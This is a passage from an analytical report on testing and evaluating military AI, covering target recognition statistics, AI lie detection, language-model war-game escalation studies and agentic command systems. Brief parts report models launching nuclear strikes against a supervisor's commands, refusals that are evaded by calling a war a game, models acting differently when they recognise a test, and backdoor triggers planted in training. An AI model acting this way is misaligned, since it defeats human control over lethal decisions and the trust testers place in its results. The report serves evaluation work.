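By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the error rate after *n* trials without a failure is about 3/*n*, which is 1% for 300 trials and 0.01% for 30,000. For a recogniser that classifies 10,000 lorries a day, an error rate of 1% would mean 100 false launchers a day, and 0.01% would mean one. The true rate may be far lower than the bound, but the testers have not shown that. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so one mistake in 300 trials leaves an error rate of 1.6% plausible.

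Testing each part of the domain separately takes many more trials. Spread over 36 combinations, 300 trials come to about eight each. Eight trials without an error are compatible with an error rate as high as 31% in that combination (from the exact formula, since 3/*n* is a poor approximation when *n* is small). To get the bound down to 1% in every combination, testers would need 10,800 error-free trials.

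The trials also have to be independent, and pictures often aren't. Liezenga and colleagues used 3,316 frames from 80 videos, and neighbouring frames of a video look nearly the same. If a detector had made no mistakes on them, a tester would have put the upper bound on its error rate at 0.09% by counting frames, or at nearly 4% by counting videos. The higher figure is probably closer to the truth.

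Another assumption, that *p* stays the same, fails in war. An army that learns a net can hide a launcher will put nets over all of its launchers. Even if testers found no misses in 30,000 honest, independent trials, the recogniser could miss nearly every launcher the following week.

Software updates cause a different problem, because an update changes the weights and testers have no guarantee that the new network makes the same errors as the old one. Strictly speaking, *n* goes back to zero. Testers can easily run the old pictures again, but if the developers have seen the results and adjusted the network to fit them, an error-free run is only weak evidence that the network is reliable. The National Academies concluded that systems that go on learning in the field need continued testing, and recommended building in instruments to monitor their performance.

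An army has to retrain its recogniser to deal with the nets, and each time it loses some of its evidence that the recogniser is safe. It could retrain less often and fall behind the enemy, or accept weaker evidence. Weaker evidence seems fine for software that only suggests where an analyst should look, but it is much harder to accept for a drone that attacks whatever the software labels as a launcher.

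### The National Academies' study of Air Force testing

The Air Force's 96th Test Wing and Materiel Command asked the National Academies, a private body that advises the American government on science, to study these problems, and the Air Force paid for the study. The Academies' committee started work in April 2022, held a workshop, visited Eglin Air Force Base and published its findings in September 2023.

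The National Academies list 14 committee members, three of whom left in December 2022. May Casterline of the chipmaker Nvidia and Thomas Longstaff of Carnegie Mellon University led the committee. Half of the others came from universities, and the rest included people from companies such as Intel and, until the end of 2022, Raytheon. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who had been the first head of Maven, was also a member. The committee used Maven as its detailed case study, so Shanahan knew the subject very well but was also judging his own project.

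The committee found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI. Individual projects had devised their own methods, most of which followed sound commercial practice but would not scale. Nobody below the secretary and the service chiefs had the authority to change this across the department. The lack of formal guidance also made it hard for the committee to evaluate the testers' work. Federal News Network reported that the Air Force could not test AI nearly as rigorously as it required for other weapons, and that other federal agencies had the same problem.

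The committee mainly recommended appointing a general or senior civilian as a "champion" for AI testing, with money and real authority. It also wanted the Air Force to set up red teams, test systems against the threats those teams found, and keep testing throughout a system's life. The usual division between developmental and operational testing does not suit software that keeps changing. The committee warned that current methods may be unable to detect some attacks in advance, such as a hidden trigger that an enemy plants in a model during training.

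The Air Force's response is less clear. The committee complained that the Pentagon's chief operational tester had issued no department-wide guidance on AI. The Pentagon has since published its 2024 manual and two guidebooks for developmental testers. These fill part of the gap, though not for generative AI in operational tests. There is little public evidence that the Air Force appointed a champion with the powers the committee wanted. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Cropsey, an Air Force official, favours narrow uses in which operators roughly know what the answer should be and can check the software's work. That is sensible, but it depends on the operator having time to check.

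### The drone attack in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. The New York Times reported seven weeks later that AI had guided the drone. According to *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), human operators had programmed it to fly to the petrol station and choose its exact target there by itself, most likely propane tanks.

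Ukrainian officers, drone experts and investigators said that the drones had cameras but no antennas, and that they had found small Nvidia computers inside. One computer was unencrypted, so they could read code showing which objects the drone had learned to attack. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) adds that the drone was flying in a group of about six, none of them transmitting radio signals. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its Jetson Orin model.

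This evidence is fairly persuasive but has gaps. The photographs show computers from two other drones that had failed to explode, and the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the one that killed people. A drone without an antenna might be following a preprogrammed course, and a cheap computer has many uses. The case that the drone was autonomous therefore rests mostly on the code, which only one side in the war has described.

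Claims that this was a "first" need care. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called it the first documented case of a *Russian* drone with such a system killing civilians. By October, *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) was describing it as reportedly the first documented case of civilian deaths in Ukraine from a weapon with "no human involvement". That goes too far, since people chose the petrol station. It was probably also not the first time an autonomous drone killed someone in the war. *Line Crossed?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) relays a Ukrainian manufacturer's statement that ten autonomous quadcopters killed two Russian soldiers near Bakhmut in a test two years earlier.

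The attack is poor evidence about target recognition. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) also reports that the drone hit a building on its way to the petrol station. The known failure was therefore in steering, and nobody has shown that the software mistook a person or a wall for a tank. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert, told Kramer that the drone had trained in virtual reality. Real streets may have differed too much from the simulated ones, but that is a guess. Nobody outside Russia can work out an error rate either, because they don't know how many such drones flew or how many reached their targets.

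The Ukrainians could read this model because the Russians had not encrypted it. This matters to the argument about deception because the National Academies assumed that an enemy would struggle to get at a well-protected model. Any army that sends recognisers over enemy territory in cheap drones should expect the enemy to capture some of them intact.

Better target recognition would not have made the attack safe. If the drone had worked as its makers apparently intended, it would have blown up propane tanks at a civilian petrol station and might have killed more people. Its operators also launched it at a place where people were buying petrol, and they could not call it off because it had no antenna.

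## AI lie detection for screening personnel

The Pentagon has spent years looking for software that could tell disloyal employees from loyal ones when it vets people who handle secrets. Developers can reasonably hope to fix software that confuses tanks with lorries, because the two look different. It is much less clear that disloyal employees look, sound or write differently from loyal ones.

The existing lie detection tool for screening personnel is the polygraph, which records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and sweating while an examiner asks questions. The examiner compares the person's reactions to relevant questions, such as whether they have committed sabotage, with those to comparison questions, such as whether they ever stole from someone who trusted them. Stronger reactions to the relevant questions count as a sign of lying.

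### What the Pentagon sought

The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, asked companies for an upgrade to the polygraph called Polygraph+. According to DefenseScoop's *Defense Department moving to automate polygraph processes*, it wanted contactless sensors to measure pulse, breathing and pupils, and software that could score the results in place of a human examiner. It was also interested in software that analyses language. The unit chose two companies, Presage and Altec, to build prototypes. Potomac Officers Club's *DIU Developing Enhanced Credibility Assessment Tool* lists four universities as partners to evaluate the prototypes.

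The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which vets holders of security clearances, also studied EyeDetect, a commercial system that infers lying from pupils and eye movements. Trials at the Defense Intelligence Agency had produced mixed results by 2022, according to Biometric Update's *Eye-movement deception detection studied as part of Pentagon's vetting modernization*. DCSA's researchers responded by commissioning a new scoring algorithm from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which makes sense only if the eyes contain information about whether someone is lying.

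To detect lies in speech, researchers typically record people lying and telling the truth, extract features of their voices and word choice, and train a classifier on those features. RAND's *Looking for Lies* tested this approach on simulated clearance interviews. The 103 participants read about Edward Snowden's leaks, either in a news report or in a memo with secrecy markings. The most accurate model counted how often people used common words, according to Notes de Seguretat's *Identifying lies to improve security* (2022). Marek Posard, one of the researchers, said in ASIS International's *Sweet Little Lies* that the tools can work in a controlled environment and deserve more testing in the field. That is a fair claim for a small experiment, but volunteers discussing a text they have just read are very different from spies protecting a secret.

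As of July 2026, the Pentagon was preparing AI tools to estimate trustworthiness from text, voices and faces, according to declassified slides and earlier official statements described in *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (Sternstein, 2026). Scientists, national security lawyers and AI auditors objected that such scanning has no scientific backing and would compound errors. When Defense News asked about the criticism, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) replied on 30 September that its current polygraph research excluded generative AI, large language models, voice analysis and facial expression analysis. It said it would keep monitoring these technologies for possible later use.

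This was at most a partial retreat. Sternstein noted that DCSA did not address the slides' other models, which researchers had been developing to find "deceptive speech" patterns in spoken and written language. The exclusions also do not rule out eye tracking or contactless pulse measurement.

### Construct validity

*The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review for Congress by a committee of scientists at the National Research Council, distinguishes two kinds of validity. A test has criterion validity, or accuracy, if its results match the truth for the people who took it. It has construct validity if the signal it measures tracks what users infer from it, and if there is evidence for each step from the signal to that inference.

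Polygraph testing relies on four steps: lying causes psychological arousal, arousal changes the body, the instrument records the change, and the scoring picks out the part due to lying. The instrument records the change well, but people also become aroused for other reasons, such as fear that the examiner won't believe them. The National Research Council cited evidence that truthful members of stigmatised groups may react the way examiners expect liars to. Speaking about newer devices, Ewout Meijer, a psychologist who studies lie detection, told The Intercept (2023) that scientists have been able to measure emotions for decades, but that a strong emotion might mean someone is lying or is honest and nervous.

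An airport X-ray machine has much better construct validity. Engineers know how different materials absorb X-rays, so they have reason to expect the machine to reveal a gun even if a smuggler packs it in a way nobody has tested. A guard can also open the bag if the image looks suspicious.

### Why more data would not repair it

Suppose an honest engineer who is terrified of losing her job has the same pulse, sweat and pupils as a spy. Software that has only those readings must give both the same score. A better camera would measure her pulse more precisely, and more training data would give a better estimate of how many people with such readings are lying, but neither would distinguish her from the spy. The best any software can do with readings *x* is estimate P(lying | *x*). If *x* is equally common among liars and honest people, that probability is the share of liars in the population,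 however many examples the developers collect.

Real signals may overlap less than that, so better scoring could still help a little. In 2003 the National Research Council expected only modest gains from computerised scoring. Modern machine learning can probably extract more from a recording than the programs of that time could, but it is still limited by the information the recording contains.

Training data for lie detection is also hard to label correctly. An analyst can check a doubtful label in a set of tank pictures by looking at the picture again, but nobody can look up whether a clearance applicant lied. Any undiscovered spy would appear in the data as an honest employee. Laboratory researchers avoid this problem by telling volunteers to lie, but the software then learns how people behave when they lie on instruction, which may differ from how applicants behave when they lie by choice.

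Results from actual screening can be even more misleading. At the Department of Energy, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, 85 of the first 2,000 employees screened reacted strongly to the relevant questions. All 85 admitted minor infractions, such as "pillow talk", and the examiners cleared them. Examiners might have extracted just as many admissions by interrogating 85 people who had passed, since the committee repeatedly heard that almost everyone with a clearance has committed some minor infraction. Some officials nevertheless took the admissions as proof of the test's accuracy. A model trained on these screening results would at best learn to predict who confesses to minor infractions under pressure.

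The National Research Council accepted in principle that a test could prove accurate enough for some settings without strong support for its theory. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without understanding its mechanism, but they could see whether the fever went down. An agency that screens for spies seldom finds out whether it was right, so it has to rely much more on the theory.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

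Congress had required polygraph tests at the Department of Energy in 1999 and extended them the next year to about 20,000 employees, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003). Weapons scientists objected, and in 2001 Congress asked for the review. The committee, chaired by Carnegie Mellon University statistician Stephen Fienberg, measured accuracy using 57 studies of specific incidents, most of them mock crimes. It concluded that in such cases polygraphs can tell lies from truth at rates "well above chance, though well below perfection". Accuracy in screening was almost certainly lower, partly because examiners have to ask vague questions about unknown misdeeds.

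To show what this means for screening, the National Research Council imagined 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies. It gave the test an accuracy index of 0.90, meaning that a randomly chosen liar has a 90% chance of getting a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen honest person. That was generous, since the committee did not expect real polygraph screening to do so well. The agency then has to choose how suspicious a score counts as failing:

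| Result | "Suspicious" threshold | "Friendly" threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies caught | 8 | 2 |
| Spies missed | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees falsely accused | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Share of those failing who are spies | 0.5% | 4.9% |

With the suspicious threshold, only about one in 200 people who fail is a spy. With the friendly threshold, far fewer loyal people fail, but eight of the ten spies pass. The friendly threshold classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, compared with 99.9% if everyone were passed without a test.

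The cause is the base rate, as with the Patriot batteries that watched thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile. There are 999 loyal employees for each spy, so even a small error rate among the loyal produces many more failures than the spies do. Let *b* be the base rate, *s* the share of spies who fail the test and *f* the share of loyal employees who fail. Then

P(spy | fails) = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

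With the suspicious threshold, *s* is 0.8, *f* is 0.16 and *b* is 0.001, which gives 0.0008 / (0.0008 + 0.1598), or 0.5%. If half the people tested were guilty, as might be true of suspects in a criminal case, the result would be 83%. For half of those who fail in the screening example to be spies, only eight loyal employees could fail along with the eight spies, instead of 1,598, and no existing lie detector is nearly that accurate.

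Passing the test is also weak evidence that someone is not a spy. With the friendly threshold, eight of the 9,959 people who pass are spies, or 0.08%, compared with 0.1% of everyone tested. Yet the National Research Council found a widespread belief among counterintelligence officials that someone who passes is "cleared". Officials who believe this may relax other precautions, which makes screening unsafe as well as unreliable.

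The same arithmetic applies to other lie detectors. The committee wrote that its conclusions apply to any method about as accurate as the polygraph, and *The politics of deceptive borders* (2019) applied the base-rate argument to iBorderCtrl, an AI lie detector for European borders.

### Deterrence, confessions and combined signals

Screening might be worthwhile even if it catches few spies. It may deter potential leakers from leaking or from applying for a job, and people do confess during polygraph tests. The National Research Council thought such effects were likely, though it found no direct scientific evidence on their size. These effects depend on people believing the machine works. The council knew of no evidence that a real polygraph draws more confessions than a fake one that the examinee believes is real.

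JASON, a group of scientists that advises the American government, criticized voice stress analysis more harshly in a 2008 report. It suggested that a cardboard box covered in foil would be far cheaper and could fool people just as well, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2021). If the aim is to get confessions, an agency does not need automated scoring and should not put the scores in anyone's file.

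Another defence of AI lie detection is that human interviewers are worse at it. *Automated Deception Detection from Videos* (2023) states that automated methods can only indicate possible deception, but describes them as clearly better than chance, unlike unaided human judgement. This is a good reason to distrust an interviewer's hunch, but it doesn't justify screening thousands of people with a slightly better method, especially since they may find a computer's score harder to dispute than an interviewer's opinion.

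The most promising reply is to combine weak signals. In the example, failing the test multiplies the odds that someone is a spy by *s*/*f*, which is five. If an agency had three tests this good, with independent errors, and investigated only people who failed all three, it would catch about five of the ten spies and accuse about 41 loyal employees. That is much better than one test achieves at the friendly threshold.

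If the pulse, pupil and voice tests all respond to nervousness, their errors are unlikely to be independent. A frightened but honest applicant may fail all three, and the tests' agreement would be as misleading as the agreement between the Patriot batteries in 2003. Polygraph+ would combine several signals of this kind. The National Research Council thought combining methods might be the quickest way to improve detection noticeably, but found no serious studies of it in security screening.

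Records are probably a better basis for screening. DCSA already runs automated checks of criminal records, so an arrest on Friday can reach an analyst on Monday. Like a failed lie-detector test, an arrest doesn't prove disloyalty, but the analyst can find out what happened. Doctors often follow a crude screening test with a more accurate one, and the committee pointed out that the polygraph has no such follow-up. If agencies used AI lie detection at all, they should treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate and not as grounds for action against an employee.

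### Whether to rule it out in advance

Mass lie detection is probably the clearest candidate for a list of uses to reject without testing each product. The problem is the task itself, because spies are rare everywhere and no supplier can change that. Even under the British position, that acceptability depends on how a system works, mass lie detection is hard to justify when nobody can show that it works by detecting lies.

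An entry for "lie detection" would be too broad, because it would also cover investigations of specific incidents. If a file is missing and only a few people had access to it, the base rate is much higher and examiners can ask about specific facts. The National Research Council insisted on judging each application separately, and it concluded against employee screening. DCSA's exclusions are too narrow because they name particular technologies. A better entry would cover any software that infers deceit or disloyalty from a person's body, behaviour or language to screen people whom nobody suspects of anything specific.

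A permanent ban could discourage research that might find a better signal. The committee's questions for judging new techniques offer an alternative. Developers should be able to explain the mechanism, say how an honest person could fail the test and a liar could pass it, and show accuracy on people whose data they did not use to build the system. The supplier would have to answer these questions, and an independent evaluator would check the answers.

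### What happened after the verdict

The Department of Energy eventually stopped general polygraph screening of applicants and employees without specific cause, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Energy Dept Will Significantly Reduce Polygraph Testing*. The department declined to give up the polygraph entirely.

Elsewhere the review had little effect. The Federation of American Scientists (2012), citing an internal study, reported that the Pentagon's polygraph tests had more than doubled in a decade to over 43,000 a year, most of them for screening. A 2007 directive had already widened the programme to other kinds of "credibility assessment", and a later directive from Director of National Intelligence James Clapper kept polygraphs in security vetting across the government. In 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth started polygraph tests of senior officers and staff to find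 leakers, but the administration stopped them within weeks, according to Salon's *Pentagon ends lie detector sweep as Hegseth faces leak probe* (2025).

Confessions probably explain much of this persistence. When an examiner tells people they reacted to a question and asks why, many volunteer damaging information about themselves. Officials see those admissions every week but almost never learn about a spy who passed.

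Officials also kept some expert criticism from the public. In a 2008 report, JASON called voice stress analysis "useless" and found no scientific evidence that anyone could detect a person's future behaviour or intent. The report was unclassified, but the government refused a request for it in 2010 and released it only in 2021, after a decade of appeals. By then DCSA's research centre was moving towards testing eye movements.

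## Language models in simulated crises and command decisions

It is hard to judge whether a language model gave a commander good advice in a crisis, because experts often disagree about what to do and nobody can rerun the crisis to see whether another choice would have worked better. Yet armed forces want such advice, and Maven reportedly already includes a language model. Researchers therefore test models in war games, which officers have long used to rehearse decisions.

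Researchers give the model a role, such as leader of a country, a description of the crisis, and a list of possible actions. The model picks one or more actions, and the researchers' software works out the consequences, which are added to the prompt for the next turn. At the end, the researchers score how far the model escalated. They then repeat the simulation from the same starting position, because a language model chooses its words partly at random and may act differently the second time.

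### The experiments of 2024

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) simulated eight invented nations interacting over 14 turns, with the same model playing all eight. Each turn, a nation could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27, which ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the extra training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. They ran each model ten times in each of three scenarios.

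To score a game, they sorted the actions into six grades of severity. An action of grade *x* scored 2^*x* − 4, which gives −2 for de-escalation, 0 for keeping the status quo, then 4, 12, 28, and 60 for a nuclear strike. They added up each nation's points for the turn and averaged the totals over the eight nations. On this scale, 30 de-escalating actions cancel out one nuclear strike. These weights are a judgement rather than a measurement, so the raw counts of actions matter too.

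Even in the scenario that began with no attack, GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10 to 26. In some GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 games, the score jumped by more than half in a single turn, and the researchers found no reliable pattern behind these jumps. Nuclear strikes made up about 0.2% of actions by GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, and about 7% of actions by GPT-4-Base. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched one.

Those figures are hard to interpret without knowing what people would have done. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave the same game to 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, and to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Each model simulated 80 games per configuration. In the game, an American carrier group faced Chinese militia boats near Taiwan, and by the second of two moves a new AI weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties.

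The researchers compared how often the models and the experts chose each of 21 possible actions. They found no statistically significant difference on 16 actions for GPT-3.5, ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o, so the newer models were less like the experts. With only 48 human teams, the researchers could have missed moderate differences. GPT-3.5 also fired on Chinese vessels more often when the briefing included the president's priorities, even though one of them was to avoid escalation.

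### Nuclear crises with newer models

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a similar experiment with later models and a more elaborate game. He set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other in pairs, as leaders of two nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. Both sides moved at once. To simulate accidents, the software sometimes replaced a nuclear action with a more extreme one.

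At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. Claude used them in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times the accident rule pushed GPT-5.2's already extreme choices to the top of the scale. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender, even when it was losing.

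GPT-5.2 seemed to play very differently under a deadline. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. In one game with a deadline, it mostly held back for 18 turns, then ordered a broad nuclear campaign on the last turn. Payne concedes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the scenario may explain part of the change.

Six months later the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI, a company that has worked on military decision software for the American government, published a much larger test with a simpler format. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios and varied the country that the model advised. They ran each of the resulting 9,514 prompts five times on each of eight models, which produced about 380,000 answers. In half of the scenarios,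 the models chose how far to escalate from five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. Every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, but nuclear threats made up 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found nearly the opposite in a deliberately amoral board game. Nine models, each run 30 times per condition, advised a nuclear-armed nation on its last move. The opponent could not retaliate, and launching guaranteed victory. Five of the models launched in most runs of every condition, even when their side was about to win anyway.

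GPT-5.2 took part in all three of these experiments:

| Experiment | GPT-5.2's task | Use of nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Touchent | Make the last move of a board game that a launch always wins | 93–100% of runs |
| Payne, with a deadline | Lead a nuclear power through a crisis | Every game |
| Payne, without a deadline | Lead a nuclear power through a crisis | 17% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Advise a real country, choosing one of five options | Under 2% of answers |

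Some of the gap arises because one figure is per game and the other is per answer. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, and a 2% chance per turn would give a 28% chance over 16 turns (1 − 0.98^16), still far short of every game. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the set-up: the rules, the wording and the history of the crisis.

### Which faults persist

Newer models still escalate in games, but the reason is more often apparent. The sudden escalations of 2024 had no reliable pattern, whereas Payne's models usually wrote down a recognisable motive, such as a deadline or lost territory. As Payne acknowledges, a written reason may not be the real cause of a choice. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 models in which stronger reasoning did not reduce catastrophic choices and models launched nuclear strikes against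 a supervisor's commands.

Inconsistency is the persistent fault with the best evidence. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same escalation question five times, with the options in random order, all five answers agreed for only 43% of prompts. The figure ranged from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For 24% of prompts, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. At least four of the five answers agreed for two-thirds of prompts, which might be a fairer summary. That level of agreement would be respectable for a panel of experts, but a commander who asks a model only once cannot tell whether it would answer differently the next time.

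The researchers set the model's randomness fairly high, and an army could lower it. Doing so would make the model's answers more consistent from one run to the next, but it wouldn't improve them.

A small number of runs can also miss rare answers. If a model makes no nuclear choice in five runs of a prompt, its true rate for that prompt could still be as high as 45%, using the exact version of the rule of three at 95% confidence. With thirty such runs, the limit falls to about 10%.

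Models also remain sensitive to wording, sometimes extremely so. In Touchent's game, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning, it launched in 40% of runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese prompt. Adding an instruction to do all its analysis in English raised the rate with the English prompt to 93%, while adding an instruction to reason in Japanese resulted in a rate of 37%. The instruction to use English contains no military information, and a staff officer could easily include it without expecting any effect.

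The effects in the larger benchmark were smaller. Sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and raised the option of a strategic nuclear strike made three of the eight models choose nuclear options significantly more often, by four to eight percentage points. Changing the country had a larger effect. Models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States. This difference is not necessarily an error, because countries have different doctrines. A quarter of the answers the researchers reviewed for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

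There is much less evidence about whether models invent facts, because these games score only the models' choices. A model could make up an enemy division, pick a sensible option anyway and lose no points. The closest evidence comes from *WARBENCH* (2026), which tested models on 136 military scenarios and then hid part of the information. Claude Opus 4.6's decision quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.84 to 0.74 when 40% of the information was missing and to 0.52 when 60% was missing. Reports in war usually contradict each other, and every model did badly when many of them did.

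Whether models tend to agree with the user has been tested even less, because most of these games have no user. Lamparth and colleagues noticed that the advisers GPT simulated rarely disagreed with each other, and called this "farcical harmony". It persisted when they told the models to make the advisers argue, and describing all the advisers as strict pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the decisions. This shows that a model is poor at simulating disagreement among staff, but not that it would defer to a commander. Jensen and colleagues came close to testing deference when they added a local official's opinion to every question about arms control and about building nuclear weapons. But they had no version without the opinion, so their results don't show how much it influenced the answers. A defence ministry could easily test this by asking for advice with and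 without the commander's view in the prompt.

### From a game to a war

Critics can fairly say that some of these games encourage escalation. Touchent told the model in its prompt that its leaders expected it to win, and did not mention civilians. In Payne's game, the side that chose the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, so the rules penalized concessions. One of the two leaders was described in his profile as unpredictable, dramatic and "intuitive with bravado". Gemini then described its own style in the same words, which Payne cites as a sign of its strategic personality.

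Payne replies that every model played both leaders and kept its own style in either role. He argues that if the Cold War setting had driven the results, all three models would have behaved alike and managed the crisis carefully. This is a good argument that the models differ, but because all three had the same kind of prompt, comparing them can't show how much that prompt raised nuclear use in general. Measuring that would require running the same models with less dramatic leaders and a rule that sometimes rewards compromise.

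Touchent defends the board game on practical grounds, because several models refuse to answer when asked directly whether to launch. Refusals protect against careless questions, but they are a weak safeguard if a user can avoid them just by calling the war a game.

Multiple choice, by contrast, can make a model look more decisive than it is. Jensen and colleagues checked this by adding "None of the above" to a sample of prompts. Models chose it in 19% of escalation answers and in 14 of 24 answers about arms control. All 14 of those arms control answers proposed conditional cooperation. The researchers point out that fixed options let them change one thing at a time, and that real planners also give a commander several courses of action to compare. They had no human answers to the same questions, so they cannot say whether a rate of 10% or 20% is too high.

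None of these experiments paired an officer with a model. A sensible officer might reject every reckless suggestion, and the launch rates would then be a poor measure of real danger. Rivera and colleagues answer that officers may come to rely too much on the advice. The Patriot crews did so in 2003, but they had only a minute to decide, while officers using a planning tool would normally have hours.

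The hardest objection to answer is that the models change so fast. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models than the ones in these tests, and an army may use a version with its own instructions, documents and extra training. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which compared three models in another crisis game, cautions against treating its results as predictions about real conflicts or about models that developers have adapted for military use. A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. The launch rates are therefore already out of date. Faults found in several generations of models, above all inconsistency and sensitivity to wording, are a better guide to how the next one will behave.

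### Testing agents in command and control

A model that answers one question is fairly easy to test. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which is meant to search intelligence and operational systems continuously and offer commanders options. It uses AI agents, which each combine a model with memory, tools such as databases, and software that keeps the model working through a task step by step.

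Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) argue in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that agents undermine the assumptions behind ordinary military tests. An agent chooses which sources to consult, so testers do not know in advance what it will read. It remembers earlier work, so its behavior can change even if nobody updates it. Testers who sort outputs by type would put a recommendation to move a repair unit in the same category as one to move the unit that protects the main attack, although the second could lose the battle.

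Before anyone connects the agent to other systems, testers would define its job and operational design domain. They would run it many times on the same task, with the same version, tools and starting memory, to learn how much its behaviour normally varies. They would judge every step as well as the final plan, because an agent can reach a good plan after doing something it had no authority to do. For the most dangerous actions, programmers would write explicit rules, and separate software would block any step that broke them.

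The next stage is to test the agents together. Three agents might separately plan supplies, strikes and reconnaissance, and each plan might be sound but assume a different timetable. Testers would attack the combined system and plant known errors in the messages between agents to see how far the errors spread. The proposal cites a 2024 experiment in which an attacker got unsafe outputs 43% of the time by combining two models that each produced them less than 3% of the time when attacked alone.

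Testing would continue after the agents enter service. Monitors would look for changes in behaviour, and testers could give recent tasks to a frozen copy of the original system and compare the results. They would also check whether a correction reaches every place the agent has stored the mistake, because an officer who takes over a watch may otherwise mistake the agent's guesses for sightings.

This is a plan for tests, and nobody has yet shown that it works. Richard and colleagues based it on 240 testing practices from 26 public documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and on a dozen interviews with people they knew. They ran no experiments, and secret programmes may already do some of what they recommend. They also left the assessment of human supervision, the safeguard armed forces rely on most, to later research. They explain that supervision is hard to measure because officers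 approve more of a system's recommendations both when the system improves and when they stop checking.

### What a defence body could record

An overall verdict on a model would be nearly useless, because results depend on the test. An official who read only Jensen and colleagues might approve GPT-5.2 as cautious, while one who read only Touchent would ban it. Rankings change with the question even within one benchmark. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent advice on escalation and most often recommended no escalation, but it also chose nuclear use more often than any other model and refused arms-control agreements 69% of the time.

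Judging the task is more useful, at least for the worst cases. Models from American and Chinese companies gave unstable advice about escalation, and there is no agreed right answer to correct them against. That is enough to put recommending whether to threaten or use force on a list of uses that need close review. An outright ban seems right when the decision is whether to use nuclear weapons, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have already said that humans will keep control of that decision. The same evidence would not justify banning software that summarises reports or drafts supply plans, because nobody tested those tasks in these games.

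For every case in between, the official should record a verdict on the specific combination of model version, instructions, tools, language, task and users. An entry might allow the model to draft courses of action for a brigade's staff but not to rank them. The entry should also give the number of runs per scenario and how often the answers agreed, and it should lapse when anyone changes the model, the instructions or the tools.

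Letting entries expire would be too expensive for target recognition, where new evidence requires new pictures from the field. War games with language models are much cheaper to repeat, because software can put the same 9,514 questions to a new model. The expensive part is testing officers with the model and counting how often they catch its bad advice. Until someone has done that, the entry should not list the officer as a proven safeguard.

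## AI-assisted targeting and the Minab school strike

In the American and Israeli war on Iran, officers used software to help choose targets. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles destroyed a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed at least 157 people, most of them children.

### From sensor data to a target list

Maven began as software for labelling objects in video. The current version, the Maven Smart System, is a decision-support system built by Palantir. Senior American officials said the military relied on it to identify top-priority targets in Iran and help choose the weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026).

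Targeting starts with satellite and drone images and with what analysts have recorded about each site in intelligence databases, such as "naval base". Software labels objects in the images and puts everything on one map. Maven then proposes sites to attack, ranks them and suggests weapons. Staff check the proposals, and a commander approves or rejects them. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that staff can plan strikes by clicking and dragging in a single program, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes.

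A commander reading a ranked list of targets sees the result of many earlier judgements. One target's label may rest on an image from last week and another's on a file nobody has opened for ten years. The two look alike on the list unless the program shows how old the information behind each label is.

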